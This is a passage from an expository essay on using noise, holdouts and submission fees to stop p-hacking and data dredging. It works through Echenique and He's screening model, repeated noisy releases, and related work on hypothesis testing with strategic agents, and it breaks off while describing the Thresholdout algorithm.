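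Echenique and He prove that a little noise still helps if *w* is above 3/4 and *β* is above *w*. The dataset must therefore contain the cause more than three quarters of the time. Under the first condition, an informed proposer reports "no cause" when neither candidate fits, instead of submitting a chance match. Under the second, the hacker still submits a column, because "no cause" is rarely the right answer.

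The second condition simplifies the proof, but the owner would be better off if the hacker did report "no cause". More noise can lead him to do so. Suppose *β* is 0.9, *w* is 0.8 and there are ten records. Reporting "no cause" earns the hacker 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, and a perfect match earns him 0.2 × (1 − *q*)^10. He therefore does better to report "no cause" once the noise level *q* exceeds about 0.09.

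### A simulation with regressions

The proofs all assume yes/no data and columns that are unrelated to each other. To test whether noise also works in a setting closer to ordinary empirical research, Echenique and He simulated the regression example from the working paper, with 20 records, 20 covariates and 1,140 possible triplets. Each covariate follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is the sum of three covariates plus a random error with variance 4, so even the correct model explains only 3/7 of the outcome's variance on average. The owner adds normally distributed noise to every covariate entry, and the policymaker tests the proposed triplet on the raw data.

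The hacker runs all 1,140 regressions on the noisy data and submits the triplet with the highest R², the share of the outcome's variation that a regression explains. The informed proposer knows that the answer is one of two particular triplets and submits whichever has the higher R². The owner's payoffs are the same as in the yes/no game.

In the June 2021 version, Echenique and He found that, without noise, the policymaker's average payoff was −0.702 from a hacker and 0.562 from an informed proposer. The second figure is well below 1 because the true triplet can fail the test and the wrong one can fit better by chance. These averages imply a payoff of 0.309 with 20% hackers, 0.183 with 30% and 0.056 with 40%. The payoff reaches zero at about 44% hackers, and above that share the policymaker would do better to reject every proposal.

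More noise reduces both the harm from hackers and the benefit from informed proposers. Echenique and He plot the combined payoff for each of the three hacker shares against noise with a standard deviation of up to 2.5. Some noise is better than none in each case, and the best amount rises with the share of hackers. They show the best amounts only on these plots.

The simulation supports the theory in a setting where the true model fits poorly and competing models share covariates. But Echenique and He fixed both proposers' behaviour rather than deriving it from payoffs. They have not proved that the triplet with the highest R² is the hacker's best choice, and since triplets overlap, a cleverer hacker might learn something from how the other 1,139 triplets perform. The simulation may therefore overstate how well noise works against a determined hacker. It also covers only one design, and according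 to the 2021 paper, the model is not suited to recommending a precise amount of noise.

A later revision of the working paper added noise to the outcome as well. In the PNAS article, Echenique and He report that this may reduce the best overall amount of noise. A possible reason is that, in the simple game, flipping an outcome turns the true cause's match into a mismatch and the red herring's mismatch into a match, which reduces the true cause's lead by two. Flipping a column entry reduces it by only one. With ten records and 20% hackers, noise on the outcomes alone works best at about 0.19 and gives a payoff of 0.763, compared with 0.782 for noise on the columns.

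### Withholding records instead of adding noise

No screening scheme can beat noise in the limit, but in a small dataset an ordinary holdout turns out to do better.

Take the simple game again, with a red herring that always contradicts the outcome. Suppose the owner releases one unaltered record, withholds the others and tests proposals on all *N*. The informed proposer needs only that one record to identify the cause, so he always passes. The hacker finds a column that matches the released record, but each withheld record is a coin toss for him. He passes with probability 1/2^(*N* − 1), and the owner's payoff is

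(1 − h) − h / 2^(N − 1)

With ten records and 20% hackers, this is 0.7996, compared with 0.782 for the best noise level and a ceiling of 0.8. With two records, withholding one gives 0.700 and noise gives 0.616. With 20 records, the difference almost disappears.

That red herring makes withholding look especially good, because a single clean record is enough to rule it out. With the unrelated red herring, the owner has to release more. If it releases *r* clean records, the red herring matches all of them with probability 1/2^*r*, and the informed proposer then has to toss a coin. The hacker passes with probability 1/2^(*N* − *r*). With ten records and 20% hackers, the owner's best choice is to release five or six, which gives a payoff of 0.781, compared with 0.727 for the best noise level.

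| Setting | Best or near-best noise | Payoff with noise | Records withheld | Payoff with withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 records, red herring opposed to outcome, 20% hackers | 0.241 | 0.782 | 9 | 0.800 |
| 10 records, red herring unrelated to outcome, 20% hackers | 0.15 | 0.727 | 4 or 5 | 0.781 |
| 100 records, imperfect cause and lenient test, 10% hackers | 0.20 | 0.889 | 70 | 0.890 |

Echenique and He point out that withholding a record is an extreme kind of noise, since it makes that record completely uninformative. A holdout concentrates the noise in some records, while their scheme spreads it evenly. For the same protection against the hacker, spreading the noise evenly harms the informed proposer more. With ten records, the hacker passes about 6% of the time whether the noise level is 0.24 or four records are withheld. If the red herring is unrelated to the outcome, the informed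 proposer chooses wrongly 11% of the time with the noisy data and 0.8% with the six clean records.

Clean records are also easier to analyse. Noise in a covariate biases ordinary statistical estimates, typically making a real relationship look weaker. The 2021 paper notes that researchers can correct for this in large datasets if the owner publishes the distribution of the noise. A researcher with a random subset of clean records has fewer cases but no such bias to correct.

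### Where noise still has a use

Echenique and He's main argument for noise over an ordinary holdout is that some datasets are hard to split, whereas a noisy release still includes every record. A researcher who studies how one year affects the next cannot do much with data from alternate years, and removing people from a social network also removes their links to those who remain. The data's owner may not be able to find a sensible split before knowing what researchers will study.

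This argument is about what honest researchers can do with the data, and it doesn't show that noise stops hackers better when records depend on one another. In the example of the ten annual records, the hacker passes 86% of the time for an outcome that never changed if the owner releases the even years and withholds the odd ones. He passes 59% of the time if the owner releases the first five years and withholds the last five. Both rates are high, but lower than the 96% he achieves under 10% noise. An owner with a long series should therefore consider withholding the most recent years, unless the informed proposers need them.

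The stronger case for noise is that some agencies already add it for privacy. Since 2007, the US Census Bureau has added noise to individual businesses' figures for its annual *Statistics of U.S. Businesses*. Bureau statisticians argued in 1998 that adding noise would let them publish more data than suppressing sensitive cells would. A subset without noise would expose the businesses or people in it, so an agency that has promised confidentiality may not be able to release one.

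Researchers who use such an agency's data already have to work with the noise, so to protect against hackers the agency only has to let policymakers test proposals on the raw data. But noise set for privacy may be too weak to stop hackers. If the policymaker's test allows up to 10% mismatches and the privacy noise flips 5% of the entries, a hacker with 100 records will still pass almost every time.

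## When the test data are themselves noisy and later published

So far, the policymaker has tested every proposal on raw data that the owner never publishes. An owner that must publish its test data can run each test on a new noisy release instead. This keeps the raw data private for longer, but the noise can make a correct proposal fail.

### Why a secret test may be unacceptable

Echenique and He doubt that anyone could credibly use a secret dataset to decide important policies. A proposer whose idea fails cannot check whether the owner ran the test properly, and neither can anyone affected by a policy that passed.

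Academic research already has a similar problem. In the blog post *The authors of research papers have no obligation to share their data* (2023), Michael Stutzer writes that finance journals favour papers that use a unique dataset from a firm. The firm often makes the researcher promise not to show the data to anyone, including the journal's referees. The post's full title adds that readers have no obligation to believe such papers.

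According to a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, the White House's May 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* requires the heads of US federal agencies to publish the data, analyses and models behind scientific information that is likely to have a substantial effect on important policies. The order makes exceptions for national security and for sensitive personal or confidential business information. An agency might therefore be able to keep its test data secret if they contain confidential records, but would otherwise have to publish them.

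### How the repeated game works

Echenique and He model an owner who has one dataset and must use it for many questions over time. In each round, one proposer names a column as the cause of a new outcome. The owner then draws fresh noise, adds it to the raw data and publishes the result. The policymaker tests the proposal on this new release, and the next proposer can study it and all earlier ones. The owner can choose a different noise level *q* for each release but cannot delay publication.

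Each test needs fresh noise. If the policymaker tested a new proposal on an old release, the hacker would find a column that fits that release. The owner must also add the noise to the raw data each time. If the owner added more flips to the previous release instead, errors would accumulate in the true cause's column, while a hacker who matched the latest release would face only the newest flips.

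To simplify the mathematics, Echenique and He assume that the dataset has only one record. An outcome of "yes" means there is a problem that needs a policy, and a column passes if it also shows "yes" in the new release. The informed proposer knows the true cause of every outcome, so there is no red herring. The hacker picks a column that has shown "yes" in every release so far, which he can always find because there are infinitely many columns.

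The hacker's pick is a bait if its raw value is "no", and *b* is the chance of this. In the first round he has no release to study and picks at random, so *b* is the share of columns whose raw value is "no".

### What noise costs in the current round

The true cause's raw value is "yes", so it passes unless the noise flips it. A sound proposal therefore passes with probability 1 − *q*, and the test falsely rejects it with probability *q*. The hacker can pass in two ways. His pick may really be a "yes" that the noise leaves alone, which has probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*), or it may be a bait that the noise flips to "yes", which has probability *bq*. As in the one-round game, the owner gains 1 when the true cause passes and loses 1 when any other column does. If *h* is the share of hackers, its expected payoff for the round is

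(1 − h)(1 − q) − h · [(1 − b)(1 − q) + bq]

As *q* rises, this changes at the constant rate

−[1 − 2h(1 − b)]

If fewer than half of proposers are hackers, 2*h*(1 − *b*) is below 1, so noise always lowers the current round's payoff. When the hacker's pick is probably a real "yes", noise can help by making him fail, but it makes the informed proposer fail just as often, and informed proposers outnumber hackers. When the pick is probably a bait, noise helps the hacker, because a flip can turn the bait into a pass.

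In the one-round game, noise helped because the hacker chose his column from noisy data and the policymaker tested it on accurate data. Here, the owner adds the noise after the hacker has chosen, so the new noise can mislead only later hackers. If the owner runs a single test and never publishes the test data, adding noise to them only does harm.

### How each release helps the next hacker

A pick whose raw value is "yes" shows "yes" again in the next release with probability 1 − *q*, while a bait does so only if the noise flips it, with probability *q*. If the hacker's pick shows "yes" once more, the odds that it is a bait are therefore multiplied by *q*/(1 − *q*):

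b′/(1 − b′) = [b/(1 − b)] · [q/(1 − q)]

where *b*′ is the chance of a bait in the next round.

Suppose 99% of columns have a raw value of "no", so *b* starts at 0.99 and the odds are 99 to 1. At *q* = 0.25, each release divides the odds by three. Over five releases, *b* falls to 0.971, 0.917, 0.786, 0.55 and 0.29. The first two releases barely help the hacker, but after five his pick is more likely than not to be a real "yes".

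More noise slows this down but makes the test reject more sound proposals. *b* falls to about one half after two releases at *q* = 0.1, four at *q* = 0.25 and about eleven at *q* = 0.4. At *q* = 0.4, however, the test rejects 40% of sound proposals in every round.

Echenique and He compare *b* to a stock of randomness that the owner uses up. A more accurate test is better for today's proposals but uses up more of the stock. If the owner publishes the raw data, *b* falls to zero at once.

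### Why the owner eventually gives up noise

Echenique and He prove that if fewer than half of proposers are hackers, the owner should at some round stop adding noise and publish the raw data, after which every hacker passes.

The owner could preserve the stock forever only by setting *q* = 1/2, which would make every test a coin toss and give a payoff of 1/2 − *h* per round. Once the raw data are public, both types of proposer always pass and the payoff is 1 − 2*h*, twice as much. To keep *b* from ever falling to zero, the owner would have to let the noise approach 1/2, and the payoff would then approach 1/2 − *h*. So *b* must eventually become very small, and with almost nothing left to protect, the benefit of noise no longer justifies rejecting sound proposals.

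The payoff formula also shows when this happens. Suppose the owner considers adding a small amount of noise *q* now and publishing the raw data in the next round. The noise costs *q* · [1 − 2*h*(1 − *b*)] in the current round. It also leaves the next hacker with a chance of about *q* · *b*/(1 − *b*) of picking a bait, instead of zero, and each unit of that chance is worth *h* to the owner. If δ is the discount factor, which is the weight that the owner gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one, a little noise is worthwhile when

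δ · h · b/(1 − b) > 1 − 2h(1 − b)

When this condition fails, adding more noise doesn't help either. With 45% hackers and a discount factor of 0.99, the owner should give up once *b* is below about 0.58.

Echenique and He computed the best schedule for these values, with *b* starting at 0.99. The owner adds noise in the first four rounds and publishes the raw data in the fifth. By then, a column that has shown "yes" in all four releases has more than a 65% chance of being a real "yes". After the raw data are published, 45% of proposals lead to misguided policies and 55% to correct ones.

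A simpler schedule, with a noise level of 0.25 in each of the first four rounds, does almost as well. It gives the following results.

| Round | Chance that the hacker's pick is a bait | Noise level | Sound proposal passes | Hacker passes | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.25 | 75% | 25.5% | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.25 | 75% | 26.5% | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.25 | 75% | 29.2% | 0.281 |
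| 4 | 0.786 | 0.25 | 75% | 35.7% | 0.252 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0 | 100% | 45.0% | 0.348 |
| 6 onwards | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

If the owner published the raw data in the first round, its payoff would be 0.546 in that round and 0.100 in every later one. The discounted total would be 10.45, compared with 10.95 for the schedule in the table. Noise therefore raises the total by only about 5%, because most of the total comes from the long period after the owner has given up. An owner who cared less about the distant future would gain proportionally more. In the rounds with noise, a quarter of sound proposals fail.

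### When noise is not worth starting

Echenique and He summarise the repeated model by saying that a positive amount of noise remains optimal. This is true in their example, but the theorem also covers cases in which the owner should publish the raw data in the first round.

In the one-round game, each entry in an irrelevant column was a coin toss. With one such entry, *b* starts at 1/2. Noise of *q* then causes a loss of (1 − *h*)*q* in the first round and gives the next hacker a bait chance of *q*, for a gain of at most *hq*. The loss is larger than the gain if fewer than half of proposers are hackers. Spreading the noise over more rounds doesn't help, because *b* only gets smaller.

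Adding noise is worthwhile in the example because only 1% of columns would pass a raw-data test by luck. At that rate, with a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth starting to add noise if more than about 1% of proposers are hackers. The minimum share of hackers rises to 11% if 10% of columns would pass by luck, and to 34% if 30% would. The owner therefore needs a test that is hard to pass by luck, which in practice means a test on many records.

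### Tests with many records

Echenique and He analyse the repeated game only for a single record, but the same reasoning can be extended to a dataset with many records. Suppose that the true cause matches the outcome in every raw record, the other columns are coin tosses, and the informed proposer again knows the cause. The hacker picks a column that matches the outcome in every entry of every earlier release.

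In a fresh release, the true cause matches in a share 1 − *q* of the records on average. After *k* earlier releases, each entry in the hacker's column matches in the raw data with probability

p = (1 − q)^k / [(1 − q)^k + q^k]

and it matches in the fresh release with probability *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. This gives the following average match rates.

| Proposal | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
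| Sound proposal | 90% | 70% |
| Hacker, no earlier release | 50% | 50% |
| Hacker, 1 earlier release | 82% | 58% |
| Hacker, 2 earlier releases | 89.0% | 63.8% |
| Hacker, 3 earlier releases | 89.9% | 67.1% |

With no earlier release, the hacker is easy to detect. At a noise level of 0.1, he comes within one percentage point of a sound proposal after two releases. At 0.3, he starts closer but catches up more slowly.

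These figures assume that the dataset has enough columns that the hacker can always find one that matches every outcome. With 100 records and 10,240 irrelevant columns, the best column would match only about 69 outcomes in the raw data, and he would fail any reasonable test. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what he can achieve. He can get closer to that limit if a proposal may combine several columns.

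### Choosing a pass mark

With 100 records and a noise level of 0.1, the noise corrupts about 10 of the true cause's entries, so the pass mark has to allow some mismatches. The binomial distribution gives the following pass probabilities.

| Matches required | Sound proposal | Hacker, 1 earlier release | Hacker, 2 earlier releases | Hacker, 3 earlier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 96.0% | 26.3% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
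| 88 | 80.2% | 7.1% | 69.8% | 79.1% |
| 90 | 58.3% | 2.0% | 45.6% | 56.9% |

After one release, a higher pass mark stops more hackers but also rejects more sound proposals. Raising it from 85 to 88 cuts a hacker's chance of passing from 26% to 7%, but increases the share of sound proposals rejected from 4% to 20%. When 20% of proposals come from hackers, the best pass mark is 85, which gives the owner a payoff of 0.715, compared with 0.6 if every proposal passed.

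After two releases, no pass mark does noticeably better than accepting everything. A higher one rejects sound proposals almost as often as hacked ones.

A strict test on the raw data would still work fairly well here. After two noisy releases, the hacker's column matches all 100 raw entries only 29% of the time, while the true cause's column always does. A noisy test hides the few remaining errors in the hacker's column, because the true cause's column then has errors too. But the owner can run the strict test on the raw data only once, because it must then publish them.

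*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a regulator who faces a similar trade-off between false positives and false negatives. The applicant has private beliefs about whether its product works and decides whether to apply based on its expected profit, so the pass mark also affects who applies. In the repeated game here, submitting a proposal is free, so a stricter mark makes the hacker fail more often but does not deter him from submitting.

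### What more records can repair

False rejections are mostly a problem with small datasets. With more records, the share of matches varies less around its average. As long as the hacker's average is clearly lower than a sound proposal's, the owner can then set a pass mark between the two that rarely fails a sound proposal.

Under the assumptions above, the gap between the two averages is (1 − 2*q*)(1 − *p*). As releases accumulate, *p* approaches 1, and each further release shrinks the gap to about *q*/(1 − *q*) of its previous size. The number of records needed to detect the gap grows as the inverse square of its size. The next table shows roughly how many records the owner needs if about 2% of sound proposals may fail and about 2% of hacked ones may pass.

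| Earlier releases | Records needed, noise 0.1 | Records needed, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 250 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 920 |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 4,000 |
| 4 | 97 million | 20,000 |

At a noise level of 0.1, each further release eventually multiplies the amount of data required by 81, so even a national census would protect only a few rounds. At 0.3 the factor is about 5.4. Heavier noise slows this growth, and an owner with a large dataset can use it and still recognise a sound proposal despite many flipped entries.

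The problem is worse when the true cause does not always match the outcome. Suppose it matches in 95% of the raw records. At a noise level of 0.1, it then matches a fresh release in 86% of them. The hacker's column matches in 82% after one earlier release, but in 89% after two, overtaking the true cause. It then has the better chance of passing at any pass mark, and extra records make that advantage more certain. At a noise level of 0.3, the hacker's column overtakes the true cause after four releases.

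The hacker overtakes the sound proposal once his column is likely to fit the raw data better than the true cause does. By then the noise no longer misleads him, because he has used the releases to reconstruct enough of the raw data to find a column that fits that data by chance.

Any noise level below 1/2 eventually fails, but an owner with enough records can postpone the failure by bringing the noise close to 1/2. For a cause that matches 95% of the time, a noise level of 0.45 would keep the hacker behind for ten releases, but the owner would need about 85,000 records to tell the two types apart in the next test. Echenique and He's proof of optimal screening for large datasets applies only to a single test on raw data that stay secret.

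### Making the noise last longer

Each release uses up some of the noise, however many proposals are tested on it. The owner can therefore collect all the proposals submitted in a year, test them on the same release and publish it afterwards, so that none of that year's hackers would have seen it. The disadvantage is the delay. Echenique and He expect a conflict between researchers, who want frequent releases, and policymakers or journal editors, who want to preserve the stock of randomness. They suggest combining noisy releases with the limited access to a secret holdout that Dwork and colleagues proposed.

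The owner might also publish less. In the model, the owner releases every column after each test, but the public needs only the outcome and the proposed column to check a decision. With many records, a column that fitted one outcome will rarely fit the next, so publishing it without the other columns would tell later hackers very little about them. This would satisfy a rule that the owner publish the data behind each decision, but not one that requires the whole dataset.

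The repeated model also leaves out a benefit of publication, because its informed proposer already knows the cause and learns nothing from the releases. If he still had to rule out a red herring, he could combine several releases to choose more accurately. The owner would then have another reason to keep publishing, even though the same releases help hackers.

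## When submitting or gaming has a cost: from screening to deterrence

In the games so far, submitting a proposal has no cost, so the hacker always submits something. Noise makes him fail more often but gives him no reason not to submit. He may have a reason if each submission has a cost, such as a fee or the work of writing up the proposal. Echenique and He's data owner cannot charge a fee, but a journal or a ministry might.

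### How much noise deters a hacker

Take the simple game with ten records, in which the test requires a perfect match and the red herring always contradicts the outcome. Let *c* be the cost of submitting, as a share of what the proposer gains if his proposal passes. A hacker who cares only about passing stays out once

(1 − q)^N < c

When submitting is free and 20% of proposers are hackers, the best noise level is 0.241. At that level a hacker passes 6.4% of the time, so any cost above 6.4% of the prize deters him. If the cost is 10% of the prize, a noise level of about 0.206 is enough to deter him.

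The informed proposer still takes part. At 0.206 he passes 99.8% of the time, so he expects to keep nearly 90% of the prize after paying the cost. He decides whether to submit after seeing the noisy release. In the worst case, his two candidates are tied and he has a 50% chance of passing, so he always submits if the cost is below half the prize. Seeing the release doesn't help the hacker decide, because his best column always has the same chance of passing.

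The next table gives the lowest noise level that deters the hacker at different costs, again with 20% hackers.

| Cost as a share of the prize | Noise needed to deter | Informed proposer passes | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.369 | 88.1% | 0.704 |
| 2% | 0.324 | 94.6% | 0.757 |
| 5% | 0.259 | 98.8% | 0.791 |
| 10% | 0.206 | 99.8% | 0.798 |
| 20% | 0.149 | 99.99% | 0.800 |

Screening alone gives the owner 0.782. At a cost of 1% or 2%, deterrence is not worthwhile, because it requires so much noise that too many informed proposers choose wrongly. At these costs, the owner should keep the noise at 0.241 and let hackers submit. Deterrence becomes better at a cost of about 3.5%.

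The gain from deterrence is small here because noise alone stops most hackers. The gain is larger if the red herring is unrelated to the outcome and therefore harder to rule out. A cost of 20% would then raise the payoff from 0.727 to about 0.77, with the noise still at about 0.15.

Without noise, a fee would not separate the hacker from the informed proposer if both cared only about passing. Both pass every time on the raw data, so a fee high enough to keep the hacker out would also keep out the informed proposer.

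When submitting has a cost, deterring the hacker takes less noise as the number of records grows. The lowest noise level that works is 1 − *c*^(1/*N*), where *c* is the cost and *N* is the number of records. At a cost of 10%, this level is 0.206 with ten records and 0.023 with 100.

A cost per submission can also deter repeated submissions, which the one-round game rules out by assumption. Suppose a hacker has found ten columns that match perfectly in a release with 10% noise. Each has a 35% chance of passing, so if he can submit all ten for free, the chance that at least one passes is almost 99%. If each submission costs more than its expected reward, submitting ten is no better than submitting one.

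Deterrence works only if the hacker knows his odds. A sincere beginner who believes his perfect match is real will pay the fee, and then only the noise can stop him. The owner also needs some idea of the size of the prize. A fee equal to 10% of one hacker's prize may be only 1% of another's, and the second hacker will still submit at a noise level of 0.206.

### How a fee and a prize set a test's error rate

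Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives a similar condition for a regulator that approves new drugs. A company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. The regulator announces its approval rule in advance. To seek approval, the company must pay *c* for a clinical trial before it sees any results, and approval is worth *b*. A company that maximises its expected profit runs the trial only if the probability of approval exceeds *c*/*b*. Here *c* is a sum of money, so *c*/*b* corresponds to the cost share above.

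Companies that know their drugs are ineffective will not run trials if the probability of approving an ineffective drug is below *c*/*b*, the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. That probability is the test's significance level, which in Tetenov's model depends on these two amounts rather than on convention.

Tetenov shows that such a rule is minimax, meaning that it gives the regulator the best guaranteed payoff whatever the mix of good and bad proposals. His earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), already contains the proof. Approving a bad proposal does harm, so the regulator can get at most zero from one. The rule secures zero by deterring bad proposals, and it never gets less than zero from good ones. If companies ran trials regardless of their chances, the regulator could guarantee itself zero only by never approving anything.

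If better drugs also tend to produce better trial results, a test at exactly *c*/*b* is the only minimax rule that no other rule improves on. A stricter test would reject more good drugs without deterring any more bad ones. A regulator with some idea of the mix of proposals should be more lenient, letting in some slightly harmful proposals to approve good ones more often. As the share of bad proposals approaches 100%, its best rule approaches the fully deterrent one.

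These results assume that the regulator knows the cost and the benefit and keeps to its announced rule. Tetenov extends them to companies that are unsure whether their drug works, under extra conditions on payoffs and data.

In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), a set of lecture slides, Tetenov estimates the deterrent level for late-stage drug trials. He puts the average cost of these trials at $119.2 million and the average profit from an approved drug at $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. For the top tenth of drugs, whose sales are 5.5 times the average, the level falls to 2.7%.

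In this model, a company that repeats its trial pays again each time. If one trial is not worth its cost, neither is running several and reporting the best result. The hacker, however, pays nothing to search, so a test's official significance level is a poor guide to his chance of passing. Noise limits that chance however many columns he searches, and a fee can deter him without also deterring sound proposers only when his chance is limited in this way.

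*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a $10 million trial that leads to approval of 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no incentive to run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

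Their regulator offers a menu of contracts instead of only approving or rejecting, and each contract limits the company's profit according to the strength of the trial evidence. The contracts deter ineffective products if the average profit they allow on such a product is no more than the cost of the trial. The profit limit divided by that cost is then an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective.

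Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the regulator the best worst-case payoff if and only if every contract on it meets this condition. If the regulator's benefit from an effective product rises in proportion to the permitted profit, the regulator should offer every contract that meets the condition. If there is only one ineffective type, a company with an effective product then chooses an all-or-nothing contract. This amounts to an ordinary test whose error rate is the trial cost divided by the maximum profit, as in Tetenov's model.

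The proofs assume that companies know the quality of their products and maximise expected profit. If companies are risk-averse, those with ineffective products still stay out, but some with effective products may stay out too.

Bates and colleagues also examine simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval rules, assuming a total trial cost of $50 million. If two trials must both succeed, a placebo passes 0.0625% of the time. A company would lose $44 million on average by testing a placebo worth $10 billion if approved, but would gain $13 million if approval were worth $100 billion. Under a much looser rule requiring only one success in two trials, the company would gain $444 million on average from testing the $10 billion placebo. Bates and colleagues note that the agency is usually stricter than this.

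A deposit that the proposer loses only if he fails would cost sound proposers less than a fee. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies a related scheme in which the applicant chooses from a menu of contracts, each with a significance threshold and an amount he loses if the regulator turns him down. In the ten-record game with a noise level of 0.206, a deposit of just over 11% of the prize would deter the hacker, and an informed proposer would lose it only about once in 500 submissions.

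### When searching is costly

Search costs can also limit p-hacking. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that a correction for testing many hypotheses is appropriate to the extent that research costs do not rise with the number tested. No correction is needed if costs rise in proportion to that number, but if all costs are fixed, as they are for a hacker who can test another column for free, a regulator should apply something like the simple correction for multiple tests. That correction is too strict to use with thousands of columns and only ten records.

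McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, calculate a stricter threshold for researchers with limited resources. In their model, a scientist repeats an experiment until she gets a significant result or runs out of time or money. She completes each further experiment with probability γ. If there is no real effect and each test has a significance level of *S*, the probability that she reports a significant result, given that she reports anything, is

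S / [1 − γ(1 − S)]

To bring this down to a desired rate α, the test has to use the level

S = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ)

which is roughly α(1 − γ).

McCloskey and Michaillat estimate γ from the records of medical studies, about 20% of which either never started or stopped before any analysis, which puts γ at about 80%. At that value, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 21% of the time. Bringing the rate back down to 5% requires a significance level of about 1%.

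The stricter threshold does not deter anyone. When there is no real effect, the scientist runs 4.8 experiments on average, up from 4.2, because a significant result is harder to get. But readers can trust the stated error rate again. Unlike adding noise, the stricter threshold also works for data that are already public.

This approach fails when the search has no limit, because the required threshold becomes infinitely strict as γ approaches 100%. Echenique and He's hacker can search without limit, but noise still works against such a hacker.

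In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) distinguish two kinds of costly p-hacking. A researcher can collect new data, which costs more each time, or make many small changes to the analysis, which cost more the further they move the result. They prove that collecting new data always makes published estimates more exaggerated, while small changes can make them less exaggerated if journals strongly favour significant results. One likely reason is that small changes push estimates only just past the significance threshold, while estimates that pass by luck are often much larger. They do not conclude that p-hacking is desirable, because it can still produce more false positives.

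A hacker who stops as soon as he reaches the threshold is easier to catch with noise. Suppose there are 100 records, the test requires 90 matches and the noise level is 0.15. A column that matches all 100 records in the noisy release passes about 10% of the time, but one that matches exactly 90 passes less than 0.1% of the time. If searching takes enough effort that the hacker settles for 90 matches, the same noise protects much better.

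### Noise when people pay to alter their own data

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who pay to improve a score without becoming better qualified, such as university applicants who retake an admissions test. The university announces its acceptance rule first, and applicants then decide whether to raise their scores.

In one of their examples, half of a university's applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the university accepts only applicants who score 2, all the unqualified ones raise their scores, and it accepts everyone. No rule without randomness classifies more than half of the applicants correctly. But if the university also accepts a random half of those who score 1, a higher score adds only 50 percentage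 points to an applicant's chances, which is worth no more than raising the score costs. Nobody then raises a score, and the university classifies 75% of applicants correctly.

Braverman and Garg prove a more general result for a single score. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus what qualified applicants spend on raising their scores. Under mild conditions on the costs, there is always a best rule that gives nobody a reason to alter a score. But the university has to apply the rule it announced, even though it could do better by accepting only the qualified applicants once everyone has left their scores alone. They prove that this incentive to abandon the rule exists for every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one.

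They therefore suggest adding noise to the scores themselves, which a university cannot easily undo. They give examples in which a fixed cut-off is more accurate with noisy scores than with exact ones. In some of these, the noise also removes a difference in accuracy between two groups, one of which can raise its scores more easily than the other. The examples do not show that noise usually helps.

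Noise reduces what people gain from gaming in both Braverman and Garg's model and Echenique and He's bait model. In Braverman and Garg's model, the noise affects the decision, and it works because the improvement in one's chances is too small to justify gaming. In the bait model, the hacker still searches as hard as he can, but the noise misleads him about which columns will pass. The test uses accurate data, so the owner has no reason to change it after the hacker submits.

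The two mechanisms also respond differently when gaming costs less. Baits work even when searching costs nothing, but random rules lose accuracy. In the university example, if raising a score cost only 10% of what acceptance is worth, the best random rule would classify 55% of applicants correctly. If it cost nothing, the university would have to give everyone the same chance, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

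### Is searching nearly free?

Searching existing data is nearly free, as the cheap analyses by Miao and colleagues' AI agents showed. New experiments still take time and money, so limits on searching remain more realistic for them.

In McCloskey and Michaillat's model, thresholds must be stricter when searching is easier. If the chance of completing another attempt rose from 80% to 99%, the threshold needed to keep false positives at 5% would fall from about 1% to about 0.05%. A submission fee does not depend in this way on how easy searching is. But writing up a proposal may become easier along with the analysis, and an owner who relied on that work to deter hackers would then need an explicit fee or more noise.

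## Experiments that add noise to the reported scores of a secret test

A fee limits how often people submit. The owner of a test can also limit how much each submission reveals by adding noise to the reported scores, while keeping the test data itself secret and accurate. Most experiments with this approach come from machine learning, where entrants may submit thousands of models to the same test.

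### How scores leak a secret test

An analyst can see from a score how well her predictions match the hidden answers overall, but not which predictions are right. If a change to her model raises the score, she knows that the new predictions match more of the answers. By keeping the changes that raise the score and dropping the rest, she gradually fits her model to the hidden answers, including patterns in them that are due to chance.

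If an analyst chose all her models before seeing any score, the largest error among *k* scores on a test with *N* records would be about √(log *k*/*N*). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach about √(*k*/*N*), according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019). With 500 models and 10,000 records, ignoring constant factors, the error is 2.5 percentage points in the first case and 22 in the second.

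The competition platform Kaggle computes live scores on one part of its test set and the final ranking on another. This protects the final ranking, but the live scores can still become inflated. A benchmark that stays in use for years may have no such final check. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI competition. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged that this created a risk of overfitting.

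### How Thresholdout works

Thresholdout, the algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, gives the analyst all of the training data but lets her use the holdout only through queries. A query is any quantity that takes a value between 0 and 1 for each record, such as whether a model classifies the record correctly. She wants to know its average in the whole population. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

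1. It computes the average on the training data and on the holdout.
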